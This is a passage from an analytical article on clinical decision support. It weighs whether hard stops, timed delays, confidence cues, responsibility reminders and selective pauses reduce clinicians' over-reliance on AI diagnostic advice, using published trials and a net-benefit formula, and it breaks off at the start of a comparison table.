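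Clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes in 57% of the 194 alerts. The figure in the control group was 13.5% of the 148 cases that would have triggered an alert. The effect was large, but the ten-minute limit may have exaggerated it, since a pharmacist's phone call could come later.

Four of the 52 patients in the alert group had problems with their treatment. One got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient who should have received it preventively did not. Two others got warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that these problems could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial early. The same board had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the control group.

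The main outcome measure would have missed this harm. A clinician who gave up on an antibiotic the patient needed would have counted as a success, because they had not reordered it. The researchers also did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so, as Strom and Schinnar acknowledge, it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm.

Other hard stops have mostly had good results, at least on the measures researchers chose. Powers and colleagues at Yale University reviewed 32 articles on them in 2018. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the studies reported improvements. Four compared hard stops with soft stops, which clinicians could get past by acknowledging the alert or giving a reason. The hard stop worked better in three, and in the fourth, both types were better than no alert by about the same amount.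 None of the four compared how often the two types caused harm, although the risk of harm is the main reason to hesitate over a hard stop.

Weak study designs may also make alerts look better than they are. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which required a response. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only eight of the 13 randomised trials, one of which was Strom's. Only about ten studies measured patient outcomes.

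### Habituation and workarounds

People tend to respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which researchers often call alert fatigue. TechTarget reports that electronic records generate an alert for 6% to 8% of orders and that clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts. A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention, because an attentive doctor should dismiss 95% of alerts if 95% are irrelevant.

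Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a better definition of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review had a working measure, which just counted alerts. Ray and colleagues recommend looking for a significant and lasting fall, from an earlier baseline, in how often clinicians respond appropriately.

By that definition, there is weak evidence of fatigue in Strom's trial. The response the researchers wanted was most common in the first three months and less common after that. But the researchers had no record of which responses were appropriate. Some clinicians may have stopped reading the alert, while others may have learned when a patient needed both drugs and how to get them.

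Most of the effect of Green's box lasted for two years, even though the box should have been especially prone to habituation, since it appeared at the start of every session and the patient was nearly always the right one. Perhaps the lock helped by keeping the patient's name on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds, long enough that most people can hardly avoid reading it. This is a guess, because no group had the same box without a lock. Even if it is right, the effect of a lock on AI advice might fade sooner, because reading an explanation of an AI's diagnosis takes much more effort than reading a name.

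Clinicians who find a pause too much trouble may also look for ways around it. Of the ten studies in the Powers review that reported users' experience, three found poor acceptance. In one, a hard stop required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Some avoided the template, and documentation did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. Doctors often completed a compulsory pain assessment in the fastest way available, even when this produced contradictory records.

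Token answers on a judgement-first display would cause a similar problem. They would put false readings in the patient's record and corrupt the data in any study that used first judgements to measure over-reliance.

Some workarounds are more dangerous than the practice the restriction was meant to prevent. The American guide used to recommend that clinicians open only one patient's record at a time, since switching between records seemed to cause wrong-patient orders. Weatherford and colleagues explain that a randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in errors from this limit. Clinicians subject to the limit reported borrowing colleagues' logins and giving orders verbally. The revised guide dropped the recommendation.

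Faults in the software can turn a brief pause into a much longer one. While testing their check, the team in the Bronx found that a clinician who entered the wrong details could not order anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. They fixed this before launch, but a similar fault in a busy emergency department could do more harm than the check prevents.

Involving users in the design may reduce these problems. In the Powers review, the studies with better acceptance attributed it to involving users, revising the design several times and responding quickly to complaints. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends including physicians and pharmacists in decisions about hard stops. One hospital in the review thought its clinicians accepted a hard stop because they rarely saw it. That rarity would be difficult to achieve if every piece of AI advice came with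 a delay.

### Slips and misjudgements

A short pause is much better suited to catching slips than misjudgements. A slip is an error in carrying out a sound plan, such as ordering the right scan in the wrong patient's record. In a misjudgement, the plan itself is wrong.

Most wrong-patient orders seem to be slips caused by distraction. Green and Adelman (2016), in *New Patient Mistakenly Checked in as Another*, cite a study that attributed more than 80% of them to interruptions and frequent switching between patients. Similar names played a part in only 3.2% of more than 1,500 wrong-patient orders at another hospital. In a typical case, a doctor might open a second patient's record to answer a nurse's question, then forget to switch back before ordering a blood test.

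A doctor ordering a blood test already knows which patient needs it, so seeing the patient's name or photograph on the screen is enough to reveal a mistake. This may be why clinicians in Green's study needed less than a second longer when they had the wrong patient.

By contrast, a doctor who has accepted a wrong AI diagnosis meant to place the order on the screen, so rereading it gives them no reason to stop. To find the mistake, they would have to go back to the patient's symptoms and test results and know enough to see that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Lyell's medical students often failed to do this even with unlimited time and the right drug page open, and Norman's residents diagnosed no better when they took an extra 20 seconds. Green's 30% is therefore a poor guide to how much a short delay would reduce over-reliance on AI.

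Clinicians who use AI also make slips. A doctor might click "accept" beside the wrong suggestion in a list, or sign an AI-written note in the wrong patient's record. A minimum review time of two or three seconds could plausibly prevent some of these slips, especially if the screen showed the patient's name and the chosen action in large type.

A hospital could easily mistake a reduction in slips for a reduction in misjudgements. Suppose it adds a pause to its AI tool and counts how often clinicians accept a suggestion and then cancel it within ten minutes, much as the retract-and-reorder measure does. The count would consist mostly of slips, because a clinician who believes a wrong suggestion has no reason to cancel it. The count could fall by a third while over-reliance stayed the same. To detect a change in over-reliance, the hospital would need someone else to judge whether the accepted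 advice was right, for instance specialists reviewing a random sample of cases.

The hard stop in Strom's trial changed what doctors prescribed, probably because it made one combination of drugs difficult to order rather than because it gave them time to reflect. This can work when a hospital knows in advance that an order is nearly always wrong and can list the exceptions, but listing them can be hard, as the treatment problems of four patients in the trial showed. With AI advice, nobody knows in advance which suggestions are wrong, so a hard stop would have to block them all, including the many that are right, or rely on some other sign of a problem, such as a conflict with the patient's recorded allergies.

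## What a delay costs and when it pays

A delay that helps clinicians catch some of the AI's mistakes can still do more harm than good. It may lead them to reject correct advice more often, it takes up their time, and it postpones treatment in an emergency. A hospital can roughly estimate each of these harms.

### Errors prevented and errors added

Let p be the share of cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. In those cases, the delay raises the share of correct decisions by g, the gain. In the other cases the advice is right, and the delay lowers the share of correct decisions by l, the loss. Then

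net errors prevented per case = p × g − (1 − p) × l

and the delay breaks even when

l = g × p / (1 − p)

In the invented example of 1,000 patients, p was 10% and g was 20 points for both delays, so the break-even loss was 2.2 points. Delay A did net harm because its loss was 5 points, while delay B did net good because its loss was about half a point.

Nobody has measured g for clinicians who face a delay with a current AI. For illustration, the table uses the 19-point gain from Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, in which laypeople chose ingredients. It also includes a loss of about 5 points, which their figures imply, and a smaller loss.

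| Share of advice that is wrong | Break-even loss | Net errors prevented per 1,000 cases, with a 1-point loss | Net errors prevented per 1,000 cases, with a 5-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3 points | 40 | 10 |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 10 | −26 |
| 5% | 1.0 point | 0 | −38 |

The AI in Buçinca's study was wrong 25% of the time, so the gain on cases where it was wrong just about made up for the 5-point loss on cases where it was right. With an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, the same gain and loss would have added 26 errors per 1,000 cases. The 5-point figure is uncertain, because rounding in the published averages alone would allow a loss of about 3 to 7 points. Whatever the exact figure, the more accurate the AI is, the less often a delay on every case can put people off right advice before it adds errors overall.

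The gains and losses from a delay may also depend on the AI's accuracy. Clinicians who rarely see the AI fail may check it less, which leaves more mistakes that a delay could help them catch. They may also learn to sit through the delay without checking anything.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors often do more harm than others. If following wrong advice does h times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the break-even loss is h times as large. For example, a radiologist who agrees with an AI that wrongly clears a mammogram misses a cancer, while one who overrules a correct clearance recalls a healthy woman for more tests. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall, the break-even loss could be 10 points even with an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time.

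### How often current AI is wrong

Recent estimates of p range from about 8% to about half, depending on the model and the task. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) compared AI agents that work through cases step by step, testing them on the records of 546 real hospital admissions for 12 diseases. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 91.7% of the diagnoses right, and one using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B got 86.1%.

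*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same hospital database but set a harder task. Ten models were given only what was known when a patient with chest pain arrived in the emergency department, and then had to choose which tests to order. The best model diagnosed only about half of 400 cases correctly, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of time-critical diagnoses such as heart attacks. All ten were open-weight models, which tend to perform worse than the best commercial ones. The wide range of possible diagnoses probably also lowered accuracy, since it took 94 to cover half of the chest-pain patients.

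AI treatment advice may be less reliable than AI diagnosis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), 32 models had to request clinical information one item at a time. They averaged 66.6% on diagnosis and 58.8% on treatment recommendations. If a hospital's own tool shows the same gap, a delay would be easier to justify before a treatment order than before a diagnosis.

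An AI that is often wrong may still be more accurate than the doctors it advises. Wu and colleagues gave their chest-pain task to four emergency physicians in China, who averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale over 307 cases. The best model scored 3.41 on the same cases. That model missed 24.8% of the time-critical diagnoses, while the physicians missed 33.6%, with individual rates from 25.6% to 50.0%. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were reading machine-translated records in an unfamiliar system.

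Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, found a similar gap with real emergency patients in Boston. At triage, an OpenAI model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two physicians. The gap shrank as more information became available. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's new diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

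The doctor's own accuracy affects both terms of the formula. A doctor who is much less accurate than the AI will correct fewer of its mistakes, so the gain is smaller. When that doctor rejects correct advice, the decision they make instead is more likely to be wrong, so the loss is larger. The same delay on the same tool might help a specialist but harm a trainee.

### Physicians' corrections and reversals

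One experiment suggests how much accuracy physicians have to lose. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

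Everyone answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show what the judgement-first display contributed. But the results suggest that a further obstacle, such as a minimum review time before changing an answer, could do more harm than good. This would happen if it prevented half of the 23 harmful changes but also more than about one in ten of the helpful ones.

The harmful changes also look hard to prevent with a delay. Before changing an answer, the physicians had to judge whether each source supported the AI, so they had already done some checking. In 48 cases, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI, and in two of the 25 where they thought none did. More time with a source that looks convincing might not change many minds, though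 the numbers are small and the researchers did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally.

### Delaying only the doubtful cases

A hospital can delay only the doubtful cases. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested a way to identify them. A small language model diagnosed 551 acute cases and got 16% of them wrong. The researchers then gave the same model the evidence it had collected, without its diagnosis or reasoning, and asked it to rate whether the evidence was sufficient for a diagnosis.

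In the half of cases with the highest ratings, about 1% of the diagnoses were wrong. The lower-rated half contained 97% of the errors, and about 31% of its diagnoses were wrong. If a delay gains 19 points on wrong diagnoses, it breaks even when it loses 8.5 points on correct diagnoses in the lower-rated half, or 0.2 points in the higher-rated half.

Qiu and colleagues want hospitals to accept the highly rated diagnoses without review, but a hospital could also use the ratings to decide which cases to delay. With Buçinca's gain of 19 points and loss of 5, delaying every case would add about 12 errors per 1,000, while delaying only the lower-rated half would prevent about 12 and take half as much time.

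This works only if the ratings separate good diagnoses from bad ones, which they did not always do. The small model was right less than half the time on a set of cases from many specialties, and the researchers' safety test sent every one of those cases to a clinician. A hospital would need to check the ratings against its own patients before relying on them.

### Clinicians' time per error prevented

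A 30-second delay on each of 1,000 cases takes 8.3 hours in total. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time and the delay has Buçinca's gain and loss, it prevents a net ten errors, or one for every 50 minutes of delay. The result is the same if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the loss is only 1 point. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the loss is 1 point, the delay still takes 8.3 hours but the net number of errors prevented is zero.

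By NEJM Journal Watch's estimate, Green's identity check took 1.5 hours per averted error. To match that, a 30-second wait would have to prevent a net five or six errors per 1,000 cases. Suppose the wait raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong. It could then lower accuracy when the AI was right by no more than 1.5 points if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, or 0.4 points if it is wrong 5% of the time.

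But 1.5 hours is a questionable benchmark, because it is the time one safeguard took, not the time an averted error is worth. Preventing a wrong diagnosis could be worth much more time than preventing an order that the clinician would have cancelled within minutes. On the other hand, the patient photographs that Salmasian and colleagues studied took no extra clinician time.

A hospital could instead spend the 8.3 hours on 50 ten-minute specialist reviews. If 31% of the AI diagnoses they reviewed were wrong, as in the doubtful half of Qiu's cases, the specialists would see about 15 mistakes. They wouldn't catch all of them, and the original clinicians would have caught some anyway, but the reviews may still be a better use of the time than 1,000 short waits.

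Clinicians may lose less than 8.3 hours if they use the wait to work on the case. A radiologist who would have spent 25 seconds on the image anyway loses only five seconds per case, or 1.4 hours over 1,000 cases. Clinicians may lose more than 8.3 hours if the wait breaks their concentration or if they start something else and come back late.

### Harm from late treatment

A delay also makes the patient wait, and in sepsis, researchers disagree about how much each hour matters. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever* covers 42 articles, eight of which found a link between time to the first antibiotic and death only for certain time points or groups of patients. In one of these, by Peltan and colleagues, each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 10% higher odds of dying within a year. In another, by Puskarich and colleagues, patients who received antibiotics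 after doctors had recognised shock were more likely to die, but each further hour made no difference.

The largest recent studies suggest that delaying antibiotics matters less in the first few hours than later. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* followed 15,317 emergency patients. Of those who received antibiotics within an hour, 35.9% died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. After adjustment for severity and other differences, the early group's risk of death at any given time was only about 6% lower. The risk rose more noticeably when the delay exceeded three hours. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* covered 19,515 children and found that deaths increased when antibiotics came more than five and a half hours after arrival.

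These studies are observational, and doctors don't choose at random whom to treat first. *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy* calls the link between timing and mortality "controversial" and estimates that 20% to 40% of patients with sepsis first receive an unsuitable antibiotic. If a short pause helped doctors choose the right drug, it could easily be worth the lost seconds.

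If Peltan's estimate, one of the less favourable to delay, is right and 20% of patients would otherwise die within a year, a 30-second wait would lead to about one extra death per 8,000 patients, and a 30-minute wait for a reviewer to about one per 130. If the risk instead stays flat for the first few hours, even the 30-minute wait might not harm a patient who had just arrived.

Time matters more in stroke. *Door-to-Needle Optimization in Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites an estimate that a typical patient with a large blocked artery loses 1.9 million neurons a minute. It also describes pooled results from 6,756 patients in nine trials of alteplase, a clot-dissolving drug. Alteplase multiplied the odds of a good outcome by about 1.75 when given within three hours, but by only 1.26 when given between three and four and a half hours. The drug's added risk of fatal bleeding was similar in both time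 windows.

Two models estimate the harm from delays to thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot through a catheter. *Quantified health and cost effects of faster endovascular treatment*, which used Dutch registry data on 2,892 patients, estimates that each minute saved gives a patient 1.4 more days free of disability. *Quality of life and cost consequence of delays in endovascular treatment*, a Chinese model, estimates a loss of 165 healthy days per hour of delay, or nearly three days per minute. Both figures are averages from simulations. The effect of delay at each stage, such as between arrival and the start of the procedure, is still unclear, according to *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy*. A minute's pause at an AI screen may do less harm than the average minute of delay if the team is still preparing the room.

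By the Dutch estimate, a patient loses 0.7 disability-free days to a 30-second wait and 42 to a 30-minute wait. Suppose either wait prevented a serious error in one patient out of 100. The 30-second wait would do more good than harm if each error took away more than 70 disability-free days, which a missed clot could easily do. For the 30-minute wait, each error would have to take away more than 4,200 days, or about eleven and a half years.

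So even in stroke, a pause of a few seconds may do less harm by delaying treatment than by leading clinicians to reject correct advice. Waiting for another person can take much longer, and the hard stop in Strom's trial delayed some patients' treatment by one to three days. Short pauses can also add up. Ten 30-second prompts would delay a stroke patient's treatment by five minutes, which by the Dutch estimate would mean losing about a week of life without disability. A doctor who is called away during a prompt may also be gone for much longer than 30 seconds.

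### Which decisions can bear a delay

A delay makes most sense when a decision is hard to undo, can safely wait, and rests on advice that is often wrong. The table applies the first two criteria to some examples. The last column gives untested judgements, which hold only if the AI is wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile.

| Decision based on AI advice | How long it can wait | Can doctors undo it? | Delay that might be worthwhile |
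|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a breast after an AI-assisted biopsy reading | Days | No | A recorded judgement first, then a second pathologist |
| Recalling a woman after a screening mammogram | Days | Mostly | A recorded judgement first, or a later check of disagreements |
| Renewing a long-term, low-risk prescription | Days | Yes | Usually none, as the next visit can correct a mistake |
| Giving antibiotics for suspected sepsis | Up to a few hours, less in shock | Partly | Seconds, to check allergies and the choice of drug |
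| Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke | Minutes | No | Seconds, to check the risk of bleeding |
| Giving a shock in cardiac arrest | Seconds | No | None |

The stroke drug is the hardest case because it is urgent and irreversible. The hospital can make it easier by choosing where to put the pause. It should call the stroke team as soon as an AI alert flags a possible stroke, since it can easily send them away again. The check belongs just before the drug is given, and someone can do it while others prepare the patient. Similarly, a pause at the fluid order would not have delayed the sepsis flag for Hart's patient in Nevada.

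Hospitals already sort some decisions by urgency. According to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, inspectors of American hospitals expect a pharmacist to review nearly every medication order before the patient gets the drug, but they allow exceptions when a patient is critically ill and waiting could do harm. The FDA also treats software for time-critical decisions separately.

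An exception for urgent cases needs some supervision, or clinicians may declare everything urgent to avoid the wait. A hospital could let anyone skip the delay with one click, record each use and review a sample later. Choosing the pauses in advance would also help. Lee and colleagues describe surgeons planning a pause before the part of an operation they expect to be difficult, which is easier than deciding to pause mid-operation.

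Even when a decision otherwise suits a delay, the AI can be too accurate for the delay to be worthwhile. For example, an AI might misread only 1% of biopsies, and a delay might raise clinicians' accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong. If all errors count equally, the delay does more harm than good once it lowers their accuracy by more than 0.2 points when the AI is right. But removing a healthy breast is much worse than ordering an unnecessary second biopsy. If it is ten times as bad, the limit rises to 1.9 points, and if it is fifty times as bad, to nearly 10.

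## Other ways to make clinicians check AI advice

A delay takes up the same time whether or not the clinician checks anything. Other designs try to prompt a check without making anyone wait. They can flag the answers most likely to be wrong, remind clinicians that they are responsible, or explain the AI's reasoning. A system can also pause only in doubtful cases.

### A traffic light on each answer

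*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial led by Qazi, tested warnings on 72 physicians. Participants needed at least ten hours of training on language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

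The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, shown to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, averaged across three AI models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered the average score by 14 points. The cues may therefore offset about half of that drop, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

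The trial's abstract reports only the average score over all six cases, not separate results for right and wrong advice, and doesn't report how long physicians took. If the cues helped only where the advice was wrong, they raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. They may also have made some physicians less likely to follow right advice, which would matter more in a hospital, where less of the advice is wrong. If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a 1.7-point loss on right advice would cancel a 15-point gain on wrong advice, according to the net-benefit formula.

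The traffic light gives physicians new information about which of the six recommendations might contain an error, whereas a 30-second delay does not. But physicians may simply have followed the light, relying on three other AI models instead of ChatGPT. That works only if the other models can detect the error. They can probably detect errors planted by researchers more easily than ChatGPT's own, because a case that causes one model to make an error may do the same to the others.

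*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests how much harm a shared mistake could do, though it studied quiz teams using AI helpers and did not test clinicians. Teams that started with the right answer gave it up for wrong AI advice only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A green light on a wrong diagnosis could be similarly persuasive. Repeating the trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would be a harder test. Separate groups for each cue would show whether the reminder of average accuracy adds anything.

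### Reminding physicians who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (published in July 2026, trial ISRCTN16943519), Liu and Wu tested reminders about responsibility on 96 licensed physicians. Each physician worked through ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, diagnosing each one before seeing a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. Physicians could revise their diagnosis only if it differed from GPT-5.2's. All four groups therefore used a judgement-first display, and they differed only in the software's messages about responsibility.

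One group of 24 read that physicians were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group saw a reminder about responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group received no statement.

The control group's final diagnoses were right 59% of the time. Full responsibility made no difference (60%), and equal responsibility may have made the physicians worse (50%), though that drop was not statistically significant. The group that got reminders when there was a disagreement reached 72%, 12.5 points above the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The groups' first answers were about equally accurate, so the gain came after the physicians saw the AI's diagnosis.

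The reminders seem to have helped physicians choose when to change their minds. The reminder group and the equal-responsibility group revised their answers about equally often, and both did so more than the control group, but their final accuracy differed by 22 points. General caution would not explain that difference. However, the paper does not separate results for right and wrong AI advice, so we can't confirm this explanation from it. It also did not measure time.

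The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 points in the reminder group, compared with 15 in the control group. The reminder group's result looks almost too good, because a single case changes a physician's accuracy by ten points, so even a physician with excellent judgement would usually have a gap of more than four points. Liu and Wu recorded their plan before collecting data but registered the trial only afterwards. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias to be low but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. The trial had only 24 physicians per group, so another team should repeat it before any hospital relies on its results. Liu and Wu warn that alert fatigue could make the reminders less effective over time.

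### Explanations that help and explanations that mislead

Two 2026 publications seem to disagree about whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (npj Digital Medicine), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning helped. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without AI. The others saw a GPT-4 diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

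Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the control group and by 7.2 points over the diagnosis alone. The team concludes that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's errors, but the figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

| What the radiologist saw | AI's accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
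|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning rejected wrong advice far more often than those who saw a list, but no more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. They probably did better than the diagnosis-only group because they followed correct advice more often and also received it more often, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it more accurate. Step-by-step reasoning brought no significant benefit when the team compared only cases that all three versions of the AI got right or all three got wrong.

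Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list may have done harm by making five options look like a complete set. The comparison between formats is rough because the AI made different mistakes in each, and only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong.

Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words, and the diagnosis alone averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, the extra words take about half a minute to read, as long as the timed wait that Buçinca and colleagues tested.

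In the other study, explanations misled laypeople when the AI was wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in 2026 under another title), Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 laypeople to tell melanomas from harmless moles. When the AI was right, its prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.6 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 13.4. When the AI was wrong, the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 14.6 points, and the prediction with an explanation lowered it by 21.1.

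The team also tested 153 primary care physicians on naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong AI advice hardly changed their accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues call the physicians resilient, but they had little accuracy to lose, since without AI they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. Xu and colleagues also count someone as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so someone with their unaided accuracy would usually meet that definition without following the AI. Medical students deferred more on the same task, which is better evidence that experience protects against deferring to AI.

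The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Spitzer's radiologists had an average of almost 14 years' experience and could compare the AI's reasoning with a written history. Xu's laypeople had no medical training and could compare it only with a photograph. In Spitzer's study, GPT-4 explained its own diagnosis. In Xu's, one AI classified the photograph and a language model then wrote reasons for that label, even when the label was wrong. For example, when a harmless but irregular mole was labelled as cancer, the explanation pointed out that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which was accurate but didn't justify the label.

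Good explanations can also lead experts to accept wrong advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers interpreted 100 chest images with AI advice. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept wrong advice (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, the AI misdiagnosed a tumour of the lung's lining as a sarcoma but gave a good explanation, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted wrong advice less often.

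Citations had a similar effect in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Physicians usually gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Apparent support also made them more likely to switch to the AI's right answers (77% of the time, compared with 34% without it). Relying on apparent support was sensible on average, because the AI was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and 66% of the others.

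An explanation probably helps clinicians catch errors only when it contains something they can check. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants could see that a highlighted route crossed a wall. The clinical equivalent might be a claim that the patient has no fever when the chart records a temperature of 39°C.

### Pausing only on some cases

A selective pause applies only when something suggests that the clinician or the AI may be making a mistake. The most direct test is *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), in which laypeople answered science questions, saw an AI's answer, gave a final answer and learned which was right. After each question, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. For one group, a rating above 8 triggered a minimum review time of ten seconds on the next question, during which they could see the AI's answer but not submit their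 own. The pauses reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

A timed wait of the same length did not help. When trust fell below 5, another group saw the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer, and they rejected correct advice about as often as before. This doesn't show that a minimum review time is better in general, because the two pauses had different triggers and aims.

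The team did not test either pause on doctors, but other results suggest that trust affects how much doctors rely on AI too. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Listing reasons why the AI might be wrong reduced their over-reliance more when the list appeared only at moments of high trust than when it appeared every time.

A hospital would struggle to reproduce the trigger because doctors rarely learn the right answer straight after each case, and few would rate their trust in the AI dozens of times a day. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways to infer trust from people's behaviour and the AI's record, but none scored above 0.5 out of 1 on F1, a measure lowered by both misses and false alarms.

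The AI's own confidence is easier to obtain. None of these studies tested a pause triggered by low confidence, but the net-benefit formula gives the signal quality it would need. Let s be the share of wrong answers that trigger the pause and f the share of right answers that do. With the same p, g and l as before, the pause prevents more errors than it adds when

s / f > l × (1 − p) / (g × p)

The gain in Buçinca's experiment was 19 points and the loss was 5. With those values, if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the trigger must be at least 2.4 times as likely to fire on a wrong answer as on a right one to do more good than harm. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it must be at least five times as likely. The ratio was about 2.4 for the evidence ratings that Qiu and colleagues tested.

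Even a trigger that passes this test can miss many errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a low-confidence trigger pauses 60 of those and 180 of the 900 correct answers. On the same assumptions, the pauses prevent about 11 errors and add nine. The other 40 wrong answers are high-confidence, so they appear without a pause. Clinicians may then check them less than before, just as staff may trust an order that triggers no alert.

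A better trigger would still leave some problems. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested a system that withheld all of an AI's wrong predictions, which was possible because the researchers already knew the answers. To make the test more realistic, the system also withheld a few right predictions. The 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. When a prediction was withheld, they saw the message "the model defers to you".

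For conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding those predictions raised accuracy only to 55%. Needless treatments returned to the rate seen without AI, but clinicians still failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases, compared with 31% without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. With a pause, clinicians eventually see the advice, but they could similarly misinterpret a pause on one diagnosis and not another.

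Disagreement between the clinician and the AI could also trigger a check. The clinician would have to make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, and cases where both make the same error would go unchecked, as in the face-matching experiment.

In many disagreements, the clinician is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right and the physician's first answer wrong in 171 cases, while the reverse was true in only 48. A pause should therefore not discourage physicians from changing their answers. *From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on explanations and cognitive forcing when clinicians and AI disagree, but has no results yet.

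German breast screening already uses an AI "safety net" that interrupts radiologists only when they may have missed a cancer. Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI* describes how the safety net highlights a suspicious area only after the radiologist has judged the mammogram normal. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied the system at 12 sites, but radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of the interruption.

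### How the designs compare

No trial has tested the traffic light or the responsibility reminder against a delay. Xu's experiment varied both the explanation and whether people answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The table includes two of the delays, but the results come from different tasks and measures, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

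| Design | Tested on, and compared with | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
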